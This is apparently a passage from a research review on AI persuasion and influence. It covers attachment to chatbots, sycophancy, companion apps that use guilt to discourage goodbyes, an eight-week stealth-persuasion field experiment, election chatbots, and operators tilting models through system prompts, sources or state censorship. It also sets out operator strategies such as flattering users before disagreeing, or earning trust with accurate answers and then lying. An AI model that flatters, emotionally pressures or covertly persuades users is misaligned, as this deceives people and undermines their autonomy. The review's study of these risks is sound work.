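Some of these goodbyes were probably just politeness, but politeness alone would not explain why the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long study or the single session, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

"Attachment" here means moderate changes in answers to a few questions. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concludes that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the research has not shown true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Outside experiments, some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

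### From attachment to dependence

In the four-week trial, the topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than its friendliness did. Friendliness raised reliance by 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. The difference in reliance between the two topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. An operator might therefore increase dependence more by encouraging people to bring their problems to a chatbot than by making it friendlier.

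Giving the AI a memory made people see it as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but had little effect on most other measures. The friendly versions seemed to remember people better even when they had no memory.

In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice as they kept using it. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends or experts. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it could not show how people's answers would have changed without one. It also could not show whether feeling closer made people more willing to take advice.

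### Warmth, errors and flattery

Training a model to be warm can make it less reliable, which makes trusting it more dangerous. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer replies. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

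This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy, and Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector also increased it. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a very distant setting to 89% at a very friendly one, both slightly beyond the range that participants experienced. The friendlier versions in their trial therefore probably agreed with people more, as well as having a warmer tone.

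People may trust an AI more when it agrees with them, even if the agreement is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they trusted that AI more than a less agreeable one and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. Sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with human company.

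A chatbot cannot change someone's mind while agreeing with them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed opinions the least. An operator who wanted to persuade people through sycophancy would have to gain their trust with flattery first and disagree with them later, and they might then stop trusting the chatbot.

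### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps already use affection to influence whether users stop chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In a sample of real farewells on popular apps, more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hinting that the user was about to miss something.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether manipulative replies keep people chatting after they say goodbye. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and could then leave or continue for up to 10 more minutes. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained this increase better than enjoyment did. Participants had only just met Jessie, so the result shows that emotional pressure can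 work without a relationship. It doesn't show whether a longer relationship would make the pressure stronger.

Long-term users describe similar pressure in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). One woman's companion kept asking her to reassure him of her love. Another participant complained of being tired of studying, and the companion turned the conversation to its own needs. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A companion can thus make users feel responsible for it and can side with them against their families, but these accounts do not show how common such behaviour is or how often users give in.

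### Does trust make people easier to persuade?

The best experimental evidence that an AI can earn trust and then misuse it comes from a study of trust built through correct answers rather than affection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. On the first four, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how much influence the AI had gained or lost.

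In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, an AI that had always been right shifted people's confidence 14 points further towards its position than one that had been right half the time. The AI that had always been right could also persuade people of a false answer, although only 24 people took that part of the test. An operator could in principle do the same on a larger scale by giving accurate advice for months and then lying about something important.

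When people did not learn the correct answers, being accurate did not make the AI more persuasive. An AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. People tended to trust the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes. An operator may therefore not need a relationship to win many users' trust. People also usually get no such feedback on the subjects they discuss with companions, such as whether to leave a partner.

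Across the experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so people who were already changing their minds may have received more praise.

Other evidence suggests that an AI can become more persuasive without becoming more trusted. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, an AI argued for its own ranking of several options. It had more influence when it related its arguments to the user's circumstances, but people did not consider it more trustworthy or competent. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted their assistant more were more persuaded by it, but found no sign in their short experiment that a warm tone increased persuasion by raising trust. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people liked a human-like agent more than a robotic one but were more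 likely to follow the robotic one.

### Persuasion on an unrelated topic

A direct test would randomly assign people to spend several weeks with either a friendly chatbot or a distant one. Both chatbots would then make the same case on a subject they had never discussed with the participants, such as a local tax. If the friendly one persuaded more people, researchers would still have to rule out its tone while making the case as the cause, perhaps by having both chatbots deliver identical messages. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

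Kirk and colleagues collected data that come close to answering this question. Each week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. If the friendly versions of the AI had gained influence as the relationship developed, their advantage over the distant ones should have grown from the first week to the last. The researchers left these results for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared.

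The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues ended with a task unrelated to the earlier conversations. A chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted no more of the impossible ideas than people whose chatbot did not. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Both groups had talked to a chatbot for five days, so the comparison tests the effect of memory, not of having a relationship.

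In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people had time to get used to their chatbot before it began to argue with them, and their political views still hardly changed. That counts against the idea that familiarity alone makes people easy to influence. But the chatbot was a general assistant, and someone who uses it for recipes and emails may feel nothing like the attachment that companion users describe.

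Feelings about one chatbot might also carry over to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a month-long study in which users of AI companions also talked to a chatbot that was not designed for companionship. Their feelings about their own companion strongly predicted their feelings about the new chatbot, and the two became more alike from the third week. If trust also carries over, one company's companion could make its users more receptive to another company's assistant. However, the same pattern would appear if some people bond easily with any chatbot.

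### Children, isolated people and heavy users

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion app. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have used it in this way.

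The trial included only adults, although about 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, according to one report that Kirk and colleagues cite. Children may be easier to influence than adults, since they copied robots' wrong answers in the experiment where adults did not. That experiment lasted minutes, and nobody seems to have tested whether a long relationship with a chatbot changes what a child can be persuaded of. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have nevertheless made children's safety a main concern of new laws on companion chatbots.

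Isolated people have more reason to seek an AI companion, and Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory of anthropomorphism predicts that they will see it as more human than other people do. Using one may not relieve their isolation. After four weeks, people with a friendly AI were no less lonely and no better connected to others than people with a distant one.

Isolation could also increase a chatbot's influence without making its arguments more convincing, because an isolated person has fewer friends to contradict it. Heavy use might increase that isolation. In the five-day study of relationship advice, people became less comfortable asking others for advice if their chatbot had no personal information or only its memory of earlier conversations, but not if it had details from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on a questionnaire makes a chatbot seem more like a machine,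 so people are less likely to use it in place of a friend.

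## How much does AI persuasion achieve outside the laboratory?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's operator has to wait for users to raise the topic, or raise it first and risk putting them off. The best test of persuasion under these conditions is a field experiment that Velez and colleagues published in November 2026, in which a chatbot quietly argued with its users for eight weeks.

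### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a chatbot platform built for the study. Like ChatGPT or Claude, it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, they used the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to become familiar with it before any persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

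The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income. The chatbot was to do this only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 people used an unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them also had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

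Velez and colleagues expected the chatbot to mention basic income at least once to nearly everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had done so to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the group, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even with these changes, it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

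| Result | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hypothetical vote was on a payment of $1,500 a month to every adult citizen. The stealth effect on attitudes was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but the effect on votes was not. In seven weekly surveys during the treatment, they detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was growing.

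### Why the stealth effect was so small

Low exposure only partly explains the small effect. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, they moved by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues also found that people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but did not change their minds more.

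The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that this brevity matters more than the secrecy. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to present social media favourably and paid people to discuss the subject with it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a group whose chatbot gave a balanced view, and the difference was 0.10 three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore persuade people when they spend a whole conversation on the subject.

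Timing also exaggerates the difference between stealth and overt persuasion. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it selects people by what they chose to talk about. The effects of overt conversations also fade. If 40% of the overt effect remained after a month, as in some earlier experiments, it would be about four times the stealth effect rather than ten times.

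Overt conversations with an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would still have to reach about 9% of users to match the average effect of stealth persuasion. If they reached only 2%, the hypothetical vote would move by 0.4 percentage points, less than the stealth estimate of 1 point. Weak persuasion can therefore achieve more than strong persuasion if it reaches far more users, although the stealth effect on votes may have been zero.

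### One topic, one platform and paid users

Some features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would normally be. Velez and colleagues chose a policy that few Americans have firm views on and that comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The payments also encouraged people to use the chatbot more, which gave it more chances to raise the subject.

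Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them slanted sources. Participants had used the platform for only four weeks before the persuasion started, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. The researchers had also warned participants that they might see persuasive material, which may have put some on guard.

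The platform offered two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was a single service with a single hidden instruction. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited joined, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the stealth effect lasted.

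A more forceful instruction might have persuaded more people, but it might also have driven some away. Even with the restrained version, users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. There was no detectable drop in their trust in it or in the number of messages they sent.

### From one conversation to a population

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with expert persuaders supply numbers for the formula for average shift. The AI's effect was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points months later. If 2% of a chatbot's users had such a conversation, the average shift across all users would be:

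**At first: 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points**

**Months later: 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points**

The 2% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of users who have the conversation | Average shift at first (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

Doubling the effect of each conversation would help an operator as much as doubling the number of people who have one, but the number of people can grow far more. Reaching all users instead of 2% would multiply the average shift by 50. If the effect never faded, the shift months later would be about seven times larger. Persuasive skill makes less difference, since the immediate shift would still be about 0.19 points if a coached elite debater replaced the AI.

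The calculation can mislead, as the row for 60% shows. In the field experiment, 60% of the stealth group encountered the subject, but their chatbot mentioned it only in passing. The group's average shift was 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over one point out of 100, far below the 7.7 in that row. The calculation assumes a long, overt conversation, so it applies only to people who have one.

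Those people may also be unusual. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from paid survey participants with those from people who clicked an advertisement to talk to the same kind of chatbot. They concluded that the survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. If so, 12.9 points overstates the effect on people an operator has to attract by advertising.

A realistic share is hard to choose, partly because the available figures mostly count conversations rather than people. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. But a topic can be rare in conversations and still reach many users. On the researchers' platform, 0.7% of conversations during the treatment concerned the midterms,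 which amounted to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, though some people probably had several.

### Points on a scale and votes

An average shift in attitude does not show how many votes change. On a 100-point scale, if everyone's support for a policy rises from 30 to 32, no one changes sides, but a rise from 49 to 51 could switch every vote from against to for.

In the field experiment, the overt conversation shifted attitudes by the equivalent of about 12 points out of 100 and the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. The ratio between these effects depends on how many people started near the line between voting for and against, and on the researchers' decision to count neutral answers as votes against. It would not apply to a choice between two presidential candidates whom most voters already strongly like or dislike.

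Even a question about how people would vote measures only what they say they would do. They may hear the other side's case before election day, or not vote.

### Experiments during real elections

Lin and colleagues studied persuasion in conditions closer to real voting by running their experiments around elections in three countries. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to each person's political preferences.

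In experiments, a chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. These effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

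The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots shifted people's ratings of the candidates by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced a shift of more than ten points. One possible explanation is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, but few had thought much about psychedelics. That would fit the choice of basic income as a favourable topic for the field experiment. But the experiments also differed in their participants, timing and chatbots, so comparing them cannot show why the effects varied.

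Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
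| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because each one combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller figures. Among people who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate, support for that candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump and 5.0 for Carney. However, no group had a neutral conversation, so it is unclear how much answers would have changed anyway.

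The American chatbots also slightly increased how likely their candidate's existing supporters said they were to vote. Most of the gain came from people who weren't already certain they would vote. At least half of each candidate's supporters had put their likelihood at 100% before the conversation, which left little room for an increase.

The elections were real, but the conversations took place in experiments. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might differ in ordinary politics. The experiments measure how voters are affected by a conversation with a chatbot that argues for a candidate, but not how many voters would choose to have one.

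### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried to start such conversations themselves in 2026. Evidence that they used AI is much easier to find than evidence that it won them votes. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a person writes and sends the first text and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July.

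Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. About 5–10% of people replied, and 10–20% of those exchanged ten or more texts, which is 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. The 2% used in the population calculation is at the top of that range, and the range itself comes from a company that sells the service. The campaign that Tadepalli described got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

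Some campaigns use AI mainly for purposes other than persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel heard. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. A campaign might gain more from using those answers to choose its policies or decide whom to visit than from anything the chatbot says, and experiments on persuasion would not measure that benefit.

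CBS News says early research suggests AI texting can work, but its article appeared four days before the election, too early to report what these campaigns achieved. Reply rates do not show this either, because people who answer a candidate's text may already support that candidate. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters out of its texting, then check public records to see whether the voters it texted turned out more often. Because ballots are secret, it would have to survey both groups to find out whether anyone had switched sides. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to discuss using it, so even a campaign that ran such a test might not publish the result.

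### Covert influence operations

Governments and other groups that run covert influence operations have also adopted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some now reportedly use it to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. Earlier operations mostly posted messages and hoped people would read them. This is evidence that the operations use AI, but it doesn't show how many people took part in those conversations or changed their minds.

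The documented figures on reach come from older or simpler operations, such as the five in OpenAI's first report, which all scored low for spread. A low score makes a large effect unlikely. Reach alone does not prove an effect, however, since even Russia's large campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect.

The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit is the closest example of an AI operation with a measured outcome, but its targets had invited strangers to argue with them. An operation aimed at ordinary users would have to find people willing to listen, as would a campaign whose texts go unanswered.

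### Close elections and longer periods

A small effect can still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If 2% of voters in a contest with a million voters, or 20,000 people, talked to a chatbot that supported Harris and responded like the Americans in Lin and colleagues' experiment, she would gain about 430 votes. If those votes all came from her opponent, the gap would change by about 850. That would matter only in an exceptionally close race, and most of the gain might disappear within a month. The estimate for stealth persuasion, a shift of one percentage point across the whole electorate, would be 10,000 votes.

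An operator might also keep trying for years. Suppose that 2% of users have an overt conversation each month, that each conversation shifts the user by 12.9 points, and that 40% of the remaining effect survives from one month to the next. Each month's conversations would add about 0.26 points to the average across all users. The average shift would level off at 0.26 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.43 points, when new conversations only replaced what had faded. But if the 1.9 points that remain after several months never faded, and different people had the conversation each month, the average shift would reach about 1.8 points after four years.

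No one knows which of these is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for 5 to 10 months after their conversations, while earlier studies of conversational AI stopped after one or two months. The field experiment found no growth over eight weeks, but that is a short time compared with the years people may spend using the same chatbot. Later conversations could have less effect than the first, because people hear fewer new arguments, or more effect if people come to rely on the chatbot for news.

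## Can an operator tilt a widely used system unnoticed?

A tilt is a consistent slant towards one side in what a system says or leaves out. An operator who wanted to influence opinion this way for years would have to avoid driving its users away. How easily people notice a tilt depends partly on how the operator creates it.

### Where an operator can intervene

A company first trains a language model on a large collection of text, then adjusts its behaviour using examples and ratings of good answers, which is called post-training. When someone uses the model, it also follows a system prompt and may search the web before replying. An operator can tilt the model's answers at any of these stages.

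| Point of control | How it could create a tilt | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | More text from one side | Usually only the model's answers |
| Post-training | Higher ratings for answers that favour one side | Only the model's answers |
| System prompt | A standing instruction to take a position | The prompt, if the operator publishes it |
| Choice of sources | Searches limited to sympathetic news sites | The sources that the answer cites |
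| Suggested questions | Suggestions that steer users to a favourable topic | The suggestions |
| Refusals | Help with one side's arguments only | A refusal, if they make the same request |

An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes and change it back the same day. A tilt introduced in training lasts longer, and it also affects anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research showing that censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers.

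An operator can tilt a chatbot without retraining it by choosing which sources it searches. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots by restricting each to news sites with that leaning and adding a matching system prompt. Outsiders can also influence the questions a system suggests. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) notes that most popular search engines have policies against letting advertisers shape suggested searches, but the AI search company Perplexity has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions. A political operator could suggest questions about a policy's drawbacks and none about its benefits.

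An answer can be tilted without containing any falsehoods, so a fact-checker could approve every sentence of it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists subtle forms of slant, such as presenting only the evidence for one side or leaving out background that would help the other.

### Grok and "white genocide"

The best-known tilt became obvious within hours. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI ran on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a case in which a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers. Many of its replies were public posts on X, so people could see it repeatedly raising the subject in unrelated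 conversations.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI did not immediately say whether the same change was responsible.

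The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised to prevent employees from changing them without a review. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders check one means of control, but not training or the choice of sources. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

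Users have caught other obvious distortions. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). But Grok's distortion was unusually easy to notice because Grok changed the subject in public. If the instruction had applied only when users asked about South Africa in private chats, few would have had reason to suspect it.

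### Grok and GPT on the 2026 midterms

Researchers can look for less obvious tilts by asking a model many similar questions. In October 2026, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. They asked each question three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Yam News's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) reports the results.

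| Result | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican (of 1,437) | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Most common party among those answers | Democratic (97.4%) | Republican (91.7%) |
| Refusals (of 1,437) | 313 | 375 |
| Races in which the model always refused when it had no web search but was given the candidates' names | 43 | 441 |

Grok's refusals without web search suggest that its recommendations depended heavily on what it found online. But the follow-up test also supplied the candidates' names and parties, which may have made Grok more cautious. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok relied partly on conservative sources and that the researchers found extra hidden instructions in some of its requests. None of this shows that anyone at either company intended the result.

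The test used the service for software developers. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users would not have received these recommendations. Conversely, a model that looks neutral in an outsider's test may behave differently in the app that most people use.

The results also depend on the questions asked. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test from that June in which the model behind ChatGPT answered policy questions almost entirely with left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok also cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. A model can apparently lean left when it explains policies and still recommend Republicans, though the two tests may have used different versions of Grok.

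### Models under state direction

Chinese law requires operators to tilt their systems. Under rules introduced in 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many AI services to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

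Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while the other five refused at most 2.8%.

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they may not notice an omission or invention. When describing internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. Some of the inaccurate answers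 were probably ordinary mistakes.

Pan and Xu could not prove that the law caused these differences, but their other results suggest that it did. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable. They also refused more often than foreign models when asked questions in English, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain the whole gap. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was released before the rules took effect.

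In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of politics more precisely by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

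Outsiders can use similar comparisons to tell censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten models handled these claims much like other political material. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with them than with harmless political content (83% compared with 70%). Political censorship explained part of the reluctance of models from two Chinese companies.

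Selective silence also occurs outside China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found that models from all three places refused to answer or left out information, mostly in ways tailored to the provider's home audience.

Researchers have documented the Chinese tilt thoroughly, but the rules behind it remain in force. Exposing a tilt leads to its correction only if the operator is free to remove it and has a reason to. These studies examined the models' answers but did not test whether those answers changed anyone's opinions.

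### Writing assistants that take a side

Researchers build slanted assistants to test whether people notice a tilt and whether it affects them anyway. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

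Afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on the posts was more than twice as large, at about 0.5, so people did not fully adopt the opinions they had written down. Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

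*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of them. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without it. People who read the same arguments as a list moved less, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole effect.

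Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards the assistant's position. Reading the suggestions may still have shaped what they thought about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar process, in which people who write with AI start evaluating the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for their own.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". He says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election's outcome. But all 20,000 would have to change their votes, so if one user in a hundred did, the assistant would have to reach two million people. The experiments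 also measured opinions soon after writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

### Chatbots with a party line

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how chatbots with a hidden liberal or conservative slant affected 299 Americans. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

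The slanted and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things, a kind of slant that a fact-check would miss. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

About 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, and their answers shifted about as much as those of users who didn't. But only about 100 people recognised it, spread across both parties and both slants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate protective effect from recognising the bias.

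Warnings sometimes protect people from being persuaded. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT defend economists' consensus views in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. They first told some participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party, and showed them a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Those who were warned also wrote more and argued back more.

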